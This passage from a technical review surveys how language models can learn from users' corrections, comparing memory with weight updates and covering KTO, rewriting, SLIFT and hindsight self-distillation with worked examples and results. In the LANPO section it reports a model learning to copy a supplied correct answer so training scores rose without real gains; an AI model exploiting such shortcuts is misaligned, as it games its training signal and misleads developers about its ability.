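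The gains came only when tasks were repeated. On first attempts the agent did about as well with notes as without them, even though the store already held some lessons from other tasks. With corrections, it solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. The study therefore shows an agent learning to handle a recurring case, which is valuable in customer service, but it gives little evidence that a rule from one case helps with a different one. The feedback was also always correct, each version ran only once, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

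### When one place must win

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, worked out conditions under which context is certain to beat weights, or the reverse. They score both by the number of bits they save the model in predicting the answers to new questions. Raising the right answer's probability from 50% to 100% saves one bit. On average,

bits saved = bits stored about the answers + prior repair − decoding loss

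Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers to expect in general, for instance that every reply must be YES or NO. Decoding loss is what the model loses by making poor use of what it has stored. This loss can't be negative, so neither place can save more than it stores plus the prior repair. That is its ceiling. The context can't store more than fits in it, and training can't store more than the trainable numbers can hold or the data contain. This gives two rules:

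Context must win if S_context > min(I_all, C) + R

Weights must win if S_weights > I_fit + R

- S_context and S_weights are the average bits saved by each.
- I_all is the information about the answers in all the data, and I_fit is the information in the part that fits in the context.
- C is the most information that training can store.
- R is the prior repair.

Each rule compares the result already achieved by keeping a correction in one place with the best result the other place could give, so a developer can sometimes choose between them without trying both.

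Suppose an office has 16 clients, and each is equally likely to want formal or informal letters. Each client's preference is recorded in one note, and the test covers all 16. The notes contain 16 bits, and R is 0 because the model already encodes the two options and their odds. If only four notes fit in the context, the context can save at most 4 bits. A trained model that gives each correct preference a probability of 80% saves 16 × (1 + log₂ 0.8), or 10.8 bits, so the weights save more than the context can.

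Now suppose all 16 notes fit in the context, but the developer can train only a tiny adapter that holds 8 bits. If the model reads the notes and gives each correct preference a probability of 95%, it saves 14.8 bits, so using the context must work better than training the adapter. This second case is artificial, since an ordinary adapter can hold millions of bits.

If everything fits in the context and the adapter is large, neither rule usually settles which is better. Training can then beat context only to the extent that the model fails to use what it reads. With GPT-2, an old and small model, training beat context by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token on passages that fitted in full. The same weakness appeared earlier, when models failed to use clear feedback.

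Chlon and Huang tested the rules on a tiny model with artificial data, where they could calculate every quantity. The rules settled 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly. For real conversations nobody knows I_all or I_fit, so a developer would have to compare the two places on new questions. The paper provides a statistical test for this.

The argument also assumes that the software fills each store before the question arrives, so it doesn't cover a searched memory, where the question determines which notes the model reads. And the results are averages, so a developer can't use them to decide what to do with a particular correction, or how much weight to give to privacy or easy deletion.

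### Personal notes and general training

A simple rule would be to keep personal or temporary corrections in context or memory, and to train general, lasting ones into the weights. Some of the evidence fits this rule. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a system prompt while another model kept generating new attempts to make it break the rules. It obeyed in 27.2% of cases at first, 24.1% with earlier examples in its context, and 75.2% after updates to its weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context worked better than weight updates, probably because their agent mostly needed knowledge of a particular setting. Resisting new kinds of pressure is closer to a general habit, which examples may not convey.

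*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) supports the rule for personal facts but not for personal style. It compares an adapter for each of 50 invented users with a search of the same user's history. When a question was about something the user had never mentioned, the model with search detected the gap 99.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the model with the adapter, or 53.3% when instructed to acknowledge such gaps. When the model with the adapter missed the gap, it tended to invent an answer. In a test on 50 authors' writing, however, the adapter made each token of unseen text about 60% more probable on average, compared with 6% for search. This advantage disappeared with another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

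*WASP* (2026) is a clearer exception. It generates an adapter from each user's history, and on personal classification tasks these adapters were 11.7 points more accurate than putting the full history in the context. The bank's rules are an exception in the other direction, because they applied to any customer in the same situation but worked well as notes.

Whom a correction should affect and how best to store it are separate questions, which the simple rule treats as one. For example, one person can have their own adapter, and everyone in a company can share a note. Facts and exceptions seem better kept as text, with the conditions under which they apply, particularly if they may change or somebody may want them deleted. Weights suit a manner or skill that should show in almost every answer and is hard to describe in a sentence.

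For the tenant, a good memory note would record that this landlord ignored three polite emails about the heating. "Prefers firm emails" would be a bad note, because the model might also apply it to a letter to a grieving friend. Answering only YES or NO when a user asks for that should be trained into the weights, with an instruction in the system prompt until then.

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that experience of any kind go first into the context, then into a long-term memory that the software can refine, and only gradually into the weights. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, but following it would give a developer time to see whether other users make the same correction before training spreads it to everyone.

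## How can conversations be turned into training examples?

To train on a correction, developers must first turn the chat into data a training algorithm can use. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", developers can mark the previous answer as bad, have a model write a better one, or split the user's message into parts and treat each part differently.

### From a chat to a dataset

The work usually involves these steps:

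1. Find the messages that contain feedback. "I said YES or NO only" does, while "Is ice wet?" is a new question.
2. Decide which answer the feedback refers to. Here it is the one just before, "YES, water is wet."
3. Decide whether the feedback should affect answers to other users.
4. Build a training example from the request, the answer and the feedback.
5. Train the model on many such examples.
6. Test it on new requests, ideally from people whose conversations were not in the training data.

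Real logs contain far too many messages for people to read, so a language model normally looks for the feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. Compared with human annotators' labels on 50 conversations, GPT-4 was right 83% of the time when it marked a message as dissatisfied, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than GPT-4 agreed with them.

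Mistaking an ordinary message for a complaint can teach the model something wrong, whereas missing a real complaint only loses the developer one training example. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, by giving GPT-4o a user's first request and a later message, but not the model's answer. In one of their examples of feedback, a user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular world, and then how different social classes there saw it. Jin and colleagues treat the second question as a sign of what the first answer lacked, but it may have been just the next thing the user wanted to know. In that case, training would penalise the first answer for leaving out something the user hadn't yet asked about.

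Matching feedback to an answer can also go wrong when a user complains several times about the same thing, so Shi and colleagues have GPT-4 look back for the message in which the user first made the request.

### Marking the answer as good or bad

The simplest training example keeps only the user's approval or disapproval:

- **Request:** Is water wet? Answer YES or NO.
- **Answer:** YES, water is wet.
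- **Label:** bad

DPO can't use this record, because it needs two answers to the same request. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that can. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against some reference point. KTO likewise compares the change in each answer's probability with a reference point. In simplified form, its losses are:

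loss for a good answer = w_good × (1 − σ(β(g − z)))

loss for a bad answer = w_bad × (1 − σ(β(z − g)))

- g is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the same measure of change as in DPO.
- z is the reference point, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.
- β sets how quickly the loss levels off as g moves away from z.
- w_good and w_bad are weights that the developer chooses.
- σ is the logistic function, as before.

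At the start g and z are both 0, so with a weight of 1 the loss for "YES, water is wet." is 0.5. If training makes that sentence a hundred times less likely while z stays near 0, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 1 − σ(0.46), or 0.39. The reference point z discourages crude changes, because if the model raises the probability of good answers by drifting far from its old behaviour, z rises along with g and the loss hardly falls. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the software estimates it from the probability the model assigns to answers that belong to other requests in the same batch.

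The weights help when complaints greatly outnumber praise, as they do in ordinary chats. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 15 complaints for every message of praise, so at that ratio each approved answer would count about 15 to 22 times as much as each criticised one. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the good examples and increased the weight of the rest, and their 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

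KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, as judged by GPT-4. In a test with only one answer per request, the KTO model beat the reference answers 63% of the time and the DPO model 60%, a difference that could be due to chance, but KTO had 72% less training data. The researchers made the examples by splitting existing collections of ranked answers into good and bad ones. The results therefore show that training can work without pairs, but they don't show that users' reactions in chats make good labels.

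Training on the water record makes "YES, water is wet." less likely without specifying a replacement, so the probability of "Water is indeed wet." could rise as much as that of "YES". The model has to learn the rule from other examples, such as approved answers that followed a requested format.

KTO also has no separate step for deciding whether feedback applies to other users. If people disagree about an answer, KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards what the majority prefers. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many ideas of fairness. An example has little influence on training once g is far from z in either direction. This can keep the model from learning a wrong label, but it can also make training ignore a correct one that is hard to learn.

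### Rewriting the answer

A developer can keep more of the complaint by having a model use it to write a better answer. Shi and colleagues did this with WildChat. For each complaint, GPT-4 first summarised what the user wanted, for instance "The user wants only YES or NO." It then answered the original request again with this summary in its system prompt. For the water question, the result would be:

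- **Request:** Is water wet? Answer YES or NO.
- **Preferred answer:** YES
- **Rejected answer:** YES, water is wet.

Any standard method for training on pairs can use this example.

Rewriting introduces an error that simple labels avoid, because the user disliked the rejected answer but never saw the preferred one. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) notes more generally that a recorded reaction applies only to the answer the user received, and nobody knows how the user would have reacted to another. It instead improves a model's predictions of users' recorded reactions, since those predictions can be checked against what users did.

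In the WildFeedback data, GPT-4 judged that over 70% of its own rewrites matched the user's stated preference, compared with about half of the smaller models' rewrites. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' rewrites that didn't match, but kept all the pairs with GPT-4's rewrites, even those that didn't match. Because some users want harmful answers, they also instructed every model to respond safely, though they concede that this won't always work.

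They trained three small models on the resulting 20,281 examples. One test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 requests with a reference model's answers, and the score is corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The score of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But training it instead on UltraFeedback, a set of ordinary requests for which GPT-4 wrote and ranked the answers without user feedback, raised its score to 32.5%. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with UltraFeedback, 40.6% against 39.4%. Much of the improvement evidently came from learning to write more like GPT-4.

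The other test used 540 requests from users whose conversations were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues grouped similar requests and chose those whose users had the most typical preferences, to keep out personal quirks. GPT-4 again judged the answers, this time with a checklist of what the user had wanted. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 50.8% of comparisons against the version trained on UltraFeedback. Without the checklist, it won 45.5% and lost 38.8%. On a sample of such comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

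### Adding a profile of the user

Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, also rewrote answers, but made each training example depend on who was asking. A model read a user's messages and listed up to five points about how that person liked to receive answers. This profile went into the prompt during training. The example about water might become:

- **Profile:** Wants the assistant to keep strictly to the requested format.
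- **Request:** Is water wet? Answer YES or NO.
- **Preferred answer:** YES
- **Rejected answer:** YES, water is wet.

A profile lets a developer train on a personal preference without imposing it on every user. One user's wish for short answers affects the model mainly when the profile mentions it. This works less well for the complaint about water, because a model should follow an instruction to answer YES or NO whether or not the profile describes the user as strict.

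This approach, called reinforcement learning from human interaction, has two versions. *User-guided rewrites* start from a complaint, as above. *User-based rewards* cover requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to the request, a reward model scores them using the user's profile, and the best and worst answers form a training pair. For the water question, "YES" should score higher than a paragraph on surface tension if the profile mentions strict formats. Errors in this version come mainly from the profile, which is a model's guess about the user, and from the reward model, which may misjudge what such a person would like.

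Another weakness of the data was that a user's complaint might not fit the answer before it. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were going to train, write new answers to go between them. But the users had been complaining about ChatGPT's answers. If Llama had correctly written "YES", the complaint "I said YES or NO only" would have followed an answer with nothing wrong with it.

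A filter removed some of the resulting bad pairs. It dropped any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original answer, and any pair with a short rejected answer, because unclear requests tend to produce short answers. The length threshold was 1,878 characters, so a pair whose rejected answer was "YES, water is wet." (18 characters) would have been dropped. This filtering may systematically exclude complaints about brief answers. But the researchers clearly needed some filter, because the rewriting version gained 2.5 points on their main test without one, compared with 23.4 points with it.

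That test used the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each model's answer was better than ChatGPT's original one, and the overall score estimates which answer the user would have preferred. These are the win rates when the models had no profile to read during the test:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Fits the user's profile | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
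| Before training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Trained on user-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained with general rewards | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Trained with user-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Comparison with the second row shows how much the complaints helped. Training on rewrites raised the overall score by 19.5 points, but 13.8 of these came from the rest of the process, and the complaints added the other 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2 the complaints added almost nothing, with scores of 35.2% with them and 34.7% without. That test has no earlier conversation and no particular user, so there was less for the feedback to improve.

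Ten people also compared answers, 50 each, and preferred the models trained with the two versions to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. They didn't compare these models with the ones trained without users' feedback, so the result supports the whole process but doesn't show that the complaints in particular helped.

Training on data from 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount of data from 10 users, probably because individual users' quirks had less influence.

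The researchers also tried feedback on mathematics, for which they had no suitable real conversations. They used 10,000 wrong solutions whose steps people had already checked, and simulated a user who pointed to the first mistake with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After training on the rewritten solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four sets of mathematical and scientific questions rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users are often less reliable than the simulated user, who always located the mistake correctly.

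### Splitting the message into parts

Real messages often mix feedback that should apply to everyone with personal wishes and new requests. Suppose the user had written:

"I said YES or NO only. Put it in bold. And how do I descale a kettle?"

A rewriting model would probably produce a bold "YES", perhaps followed by advice about vinegar, and training would then favour that answer to the original question. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li and colleagues present SLIFT, which first has a model split the message into separate points. The same model then compares each point with the original request and labels it as a fix, a refinement or no usable signal.

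Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the request, and let V_c be the answers in V that also satisfy point c. Point c is a fix if V_c = V, and a refinement if V_c is smaller than V but not empty. It gives no usable signal if V_c is empty, or if the point is too vague or concerns something else.

The model that assigns the labels sees only the request and the point. Its instructions state that a user's asking for something later is no evidence that the original request required it. The example message would then give:

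| Point | Label | Resulting training data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only YES or NO | Fix | The question, the old answer and the requirement |
| Put the answer in bold | Refinement | The question and the new model's answer, with the target "KEEP" |
| How to descale a kettle | No usable signal | None |

Fixes train an adapter that changes the model's default behaviour. The adapter learns to match the probabilities that the original model gives when its input also includes the requirement, which is a form of self-distillation. For example, if the input includes "answer only YES or NO", the original model should be likely to stop after "YES". Nobody has to write a new answer, so the adapter can't learn accidental features of a rewrite.

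Refinements train a second adapter that reviews the first one's answers. It replies KEEP to leave an answer alone, or APPLY with a short instruction for improving it. When the software builds these targets, it may use a refinement only if the request or the answer gives a reason for it other than the user's wish. An answer about the wetness of water gives no reason to use bold type, so the target is KEEP. If the request had been for a warning sign, bold might have been sensible, and the target could have been APPLY.

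The second adapter can still infer too much from a request. In a case that Li and colleagues describe, someone wanted an email asking their manager for feedback on a dashboard, and the first answer did everything the person had asked. The adapter then suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points to make the email easier for "a busy manager" to scan, though the person hadn't said the manager was busy. The automatic judge preferred the revised email.

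### Does separating fixes from refinements help?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 examples from WildFB, another dataset drawn from WildChat. The model labelled 19% of the points in the users' messages as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as having no usable signal. If these labels are roughly right, a developer who treated all feedback as general would usually be wrong.

The next table compares versions of the method. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions, such as a required format, that a program can check, so it is the test closest to the water example. An automatic judge scored AlpacaEval 2.

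| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.6% | 44.5% |
| Rewritten answers, trained with DPO | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| One label for the whole message | 83.8% | 45.5% |
| Fixes and refinements both trained as defaults | 82.9% | 44.6% |
| Fixes only | 84.4% | 47.0% |
| Full SLIFT | 86.4% | 47.7% |

Training on fixes alone improved the model, but also training refinements as defaults removed nearly all of that gain. This is good evidence that a developer should keep fixes and refinements separate, though the result was less clear with a second model, Ministral3-14B. With that model, training both as defaults did slightly better than training on fixes alone, but the full method still did best. SLIFT barely changed either model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

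Without the examples marked KEEP, the second adapter learned only to suggest changes. A change that suits one request can easily violate the instructions in another, and Qwen's IFEval score fell to 72.2%, over ten points lower than before training.

The poor result for rewriting is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues made their own rewrites and didn't use the quality filter that Jin and colleagues found so important. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also a thousand times the one Shi and colleagues used for DPO. Adapter training usually works at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, but a gap that large may have put rewriting at a disadvantage.

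SLIFT gained more from simulated feedback. On MemoryBench, where a model plays the user, Qwen's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9. The simulated users were much clearer than real ones. Another model judged 97% of the first simulated feedback fully usable, compared with 50% of the first feedback from real conversations. Li and colleagues also split the simulated training tasks in half and trained in two rounds, collecting new feedback on the improved model before the second. The score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after the first round and to 54.9 after the second.

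The model in SLIFT can make mistakes when it divides a message or labels its points. Li and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3.7-Max, check samples of both steps. In the real conversations, it judged the division complete, faithful and properly separated 84% of the time. It also agreed with 84% of the fix labels, but judged about one in eleven of the points labeled as fixes to be refinements. Each of those points could turn one person's wish into a default for everyone.

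## Can a model be trained towards what it does after being corrected?

SLIFT trains a model to behave as if it had already read the fixes a user asked for. The same technique, self-distillation, can use the user's whole message. For example, a model will usually write "YES" after reading the complaint "I said YES or NO only". Training moves the model towards behaving the same way when it hasn't read the complaint. The method needs no reward model.

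### Where the idea comes from

Distillation originally meant training one model, the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, the teacher. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) used the same model for both. The teacher read a task's instructions and four examples before answering, and the student learned to give the same answer from the input alone. On ten language tasks, training raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher scored 43.4, so the student gained about three quarters of the benefit of the teacher's extra context while processing one eleventh as many tokens.

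The researchers also tried training a model to behave as it does when given an explanation of why an answer was right or wrong. The training helped more on tasks where having the explanation in context helped more (a correlation of 0.75 across the ten tasks). If a model can't use an explanation, seeing it doesn't improve the model's behaviour, so there is nothing better to train towards.

The choice of practice inputs matters too. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform a different task for each of several code numbers. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student mostly learned to recognise the text. It scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. Mixing the texts lowered the score with a wrong number to 16%. A developer would run a similar risk if their YES-or-NO complaints all came from questions about water.

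Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put the feedback into the training text. Each example contained a question, a worse answer labelled "Bad" and a better one labelled "Good", and the model learned to predict the answers. After training, the researchers added "Good" to the prompt to get better answers. The two answers in an example were often so alike that the model could copy one from the other, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training. When people compared summaries, they preferred this model's 45% of the time and an RLHF model's 31% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. But the labels came from ratings and fixed templates, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn from complaints in users' own words.

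### Scoring the old answer again

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied self-distillation to users' messages. They divide each conversation into triples (x, y, o):

- x is the conversation up to and including the request: "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?"
- y is the model's answer: "YES, water is wet."
- o is the user's next message: "I said YES or NO only."

The model's ordinary policy is π(y|x). Its hindsight policy, π(y|x, o), gives the probabilities it would assign if it were also given o, the user's next message. To compute them, the software adds o to the request, with a note that o is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.

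The model doesn't write a new answer. The software goes through the old one and records the probability of each token under both policies. The training signal for the i-th token is its advantage:

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, y_before) / π(y_i | x, y_before) )

Here y_before stands for the tokens that precede y_i in the answer. Training makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With invented probabilities, the example about water might look like this:

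| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The comma receives most of the penalty, because the answer went wrong there. "Water" receives very little, because after "YES," the rest of the sentence is likely under either policy. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

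The same update can be written as a loss, the KL divergence between the two policies, summed over the positions in the answer:

loss = Σ KL( π(· | x, y_before) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_before) )

The dot means that the loss compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Suppose that after "YES" the ordinary policy gives 0.6 to the comma, 0.3 to ending the answer and 0.1 to one other token, while the hindsight policy gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The divergence at that position is

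0.6 log(0.6/0.05) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = 1.23

The tokens the model might write there have an average advantage of −1.23, the same number with the sign reversed. Each update holds the hindsight policy fixed, so the ordinary policy moves towards it.

In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used only the advantages of the tokens in the old answer, which is simpler. This loses some information, since a penalty on the comma doesn't show that the answer should have ended there. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, measured how much such a shortcut can slow learning. There, a model condenses the user's reply into a hint for the teacher, and training uses both this hint and an overall score for the answer. The model learned simulated users' preferences in about 10 work sessions when the software compared the four tokens to which the student gave the highest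 probability at each position, and in 31 when it compared only the token written.

Some tokens have extreme advantages, and a few of these could dominate an update. If the comma's probability fell to one in a million, for example, its advantage would be −13.3. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the log ratio, to between −1 and 1 for these simulated users.

An unrelated message should have little effect. In one example, a user asked for a friendly email about a project and then wrote "What is 27*4?" The question gave the model no reason to change the email, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. When another user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues welcome this because they expect the model to write more formal work emails. But if the user's first message hadn't asked for a formal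 email, SLIFT would treat the later request as a refinement, and many other people may want their emails to start with "Hey".

### What training on real conversations changed

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues drew about 50,000 triples from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models being trained learned from complaints about other models' mistakes. The table gives the four models' scores before and after training. The hard prompts are mathematics and programming tasks from a test called ArenaHard.

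| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Most of the gains are small. On IFEval, each model gave between one and seven more correct answers out of 541. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all four models improved. The largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, was for Qwen3-4B, the model the researchers had also used to choose the learning rate. The same model lost 1.2 points on hard prompts.

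The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, whether or not they contained feedback. The model still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 on IFEval, roughly half as much as with WildFeedback, but lost 0.6 on hard prompts. The method can evidently work even when much of the data is irrelevant.

To test whether the gains came simply from imitating GPT's answers, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on those answers directly. Its AlpacaEval 2 score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9, and its IFEval score fell to 73.2, so imitation can't explain the gains.

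This doesn't prove that the content of users' messages explains the gains either. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, recommend comparing the real hidden information with empty or random information. Here that would mean training on messages from other people's conversations. They also note that on mathematics tests even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not of Olmo models. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their gains on AlpacaEval 2 were larger for Qwen than for Olmo, so some of Qwen's gain might not depend on what users wrote.

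Another group's test was less encouraging. Li and colleagues, who developed SLIFT, used the hindsight method as a baseline on MemoryBench, with simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7.

The method looked much stronger when one model learned from one simulated user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user, played by Qwen3-8B, who wanted them short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 messages from this user, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 messages they won over 95%. Training worked as well as putting the preferences in the prompt, and sometimes better. When the user's preferences switched to their opposites after 250 messages, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

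In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emojis and filler praise, one after another without losing the earlier ones. But the simulated users were told to comment only on their preferences, and the judge was told to ignore factual errors. The experiments therefore show that a model can pick up a style quickly from clear feedback, but they don't show whether its answers remain accurate.

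### Does the method pursue what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They suppose that each user places some hidden value r(x, y) on an answer. Under certain assumptions, the advantage of the whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send next, is

average advantage = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

If so, training on the advantage is a way of pursuing the hidden value, apart from the term with Z. The argument assumes that users tend to send the messages they gain most from:

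p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)

- p(o|x) is how likely message o is after request x, before taking the answer into account.
- r(x, y, o) is the value to the user of sending o after answer y. Its average over the user's possible messages is r(x, y).
- Z(x, y) makes the probabilities add up to one.

It also assumes that the model treats the message as evidence about the answer and follows Bayes' rule:

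π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) × p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Dividing by π(y|x) and taking logarithms gives log( p(o|x, y) / p(o|x) ). This equals r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y) by the assumption about users, and averaging over messages gives the result.

The researchers call these assumptions idealised, but there is a further problem. In DPO, the leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Here the leftover term, Z, also depends on the answer, so the answer with the higher value may not necessarily have the higher advantage.

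Bayes' rule also moves the probability in the wrong direction in the water example. People send "I said YES or NO only" after full sentences and hardly ever after a bare "YES". Suppose the complaint follows 20% of full sentences and 0.1% of bare answers, and both answers start out equally likely. The complaint is then strong evidence that the model wrote a full sentence, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of one from 50% to 99.5%. The real method lowers that probability, because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance. The argument therefore doesn't explain why training on complaints works, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

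### Extracting a lesson before training

A complaint is usually about one answer, and the model has to work out the general lesson while it rescores the tokens. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft separate these steps:

1. The model carries out tasks, and the software saves a record of its actions and the text that came back.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list.
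3. A frozen copy of the model, with the list in its context, acts as the teacher. The student answers without the list and learns to match the teacher, using the same kind of KL loss.
4. The improved model goes back to work and collects new records.

The training step comes from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which also applied it to lessons from mathematics problems.

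Dong and colleagues tested the whole cycle on two small grid games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target. The table gives the share of games that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights won in the first round.

| What the model learned from | In the context | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% | not applicable |
| Raw records of games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
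| Lessons drawn from the records | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Raw records helped slightly when the model had them in its context, but almost none of that benefit remained after training. The lessons worked better after training than in the context. The researchers attribute this to the student practising on many game positions that the teacher had not seen when it drew up the lessons.

A model's own experience was also more useful than a stronger model's. In Frozen Lake, a game where the player must avoid holes to reach a goal, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights won 31.1% of games after training on its own lessons and 22.7% after training on a larger model's. Its ability to follow instructions stayed close to the original level, but declined when the researchers instead trained the model on answers written by a teacher model.

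The games resemble chat only loosely, because a user may be wrong in reporting a mistake, whereas a game's report that the player has fallen into a hole is always true. The model may also write a lesson too broadly, as Claude did with users' remarks about confirmation, but a developer can read and correct the list of lessons before training.

### Why useful feedback can teach little

Feedback that helps a model in use may help it much less in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, first confirmed that Qwen2.5-7B did better on competition mathematics when it could revise a wrong attempt or read solutions to other problems. They then put similar help into the context during reinforcement learning. When the help included the correct answer to the same problem, the model learned to copy it, so training scores rose sharply but scores on new problems were no better than after ordinary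 reinforcement learning. The model often ignored solutions to other problems, since it could earn the reward just as easily without them.

LANPO, the method they developed in response, addresses each failure. The model reviews its own earlier attempt without learning whether it was right, so it has no answer to copy. When the help comes from other problems, the software selects similar ones and supplies general principles instead of full solutions. Without help during the test, models trained in these ways scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaged over four sets of problems. The larger model's lead grew from 1.8 to 5.6 points when it could review an attempt during the test, which means much of the benefit still depended on having the extra text.

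In self-distillation the student never sees the feedback, so it can't copy from it. But the teacher's guidance can still make the student worse. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), teachers read a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems before guiding students in mathematics. The students scored 56%, 56% and 63%, all below the baseline of 66%. Some of the teachers' text referred to these private notes, and a student could imitate that only by referring to notes it didn't have. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports that with the self-distillation method behind Kleine Buening and colleagues' work, performance peaks early and then declines, as the student starts to memorise details it cannot infer.

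Better scores don't prove that the hidden information reached the student, either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared teachers given the solution with teachers given only the problem. Students whose teachers had only the problem often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't, whether or not the teacher had the solution.

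These studies all concern mathematics, where the hidden text may reveal the whole answer. A correction like "I said YES or NO only" adds no information, because the request already contained the rule. But "Mention that this is my fourth email" adds a fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the request for an email to the landlord.

Suppose one in ten people who make that request then say this. The hindsight policy raises the probability of "fourth" appearing somewhere in the email from 0.1% to 50% for that person and leaves it at 0.1% for the other nine. The student sees the same request in all ten cases, so it must use one probability for all of them. With the hindsight policies held fixed, the loss used by Kleine Buening and colleagues is smallest at their geometric mean, which puts "fourth" at about 0.2%. Some related methods, including one that Robert and Qader describe in detail,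 use the KL divergence in the opposite direction. That leads to the ordinary average, about 5%, and the model would tell some landlords about earlier emails that nobody had sent.

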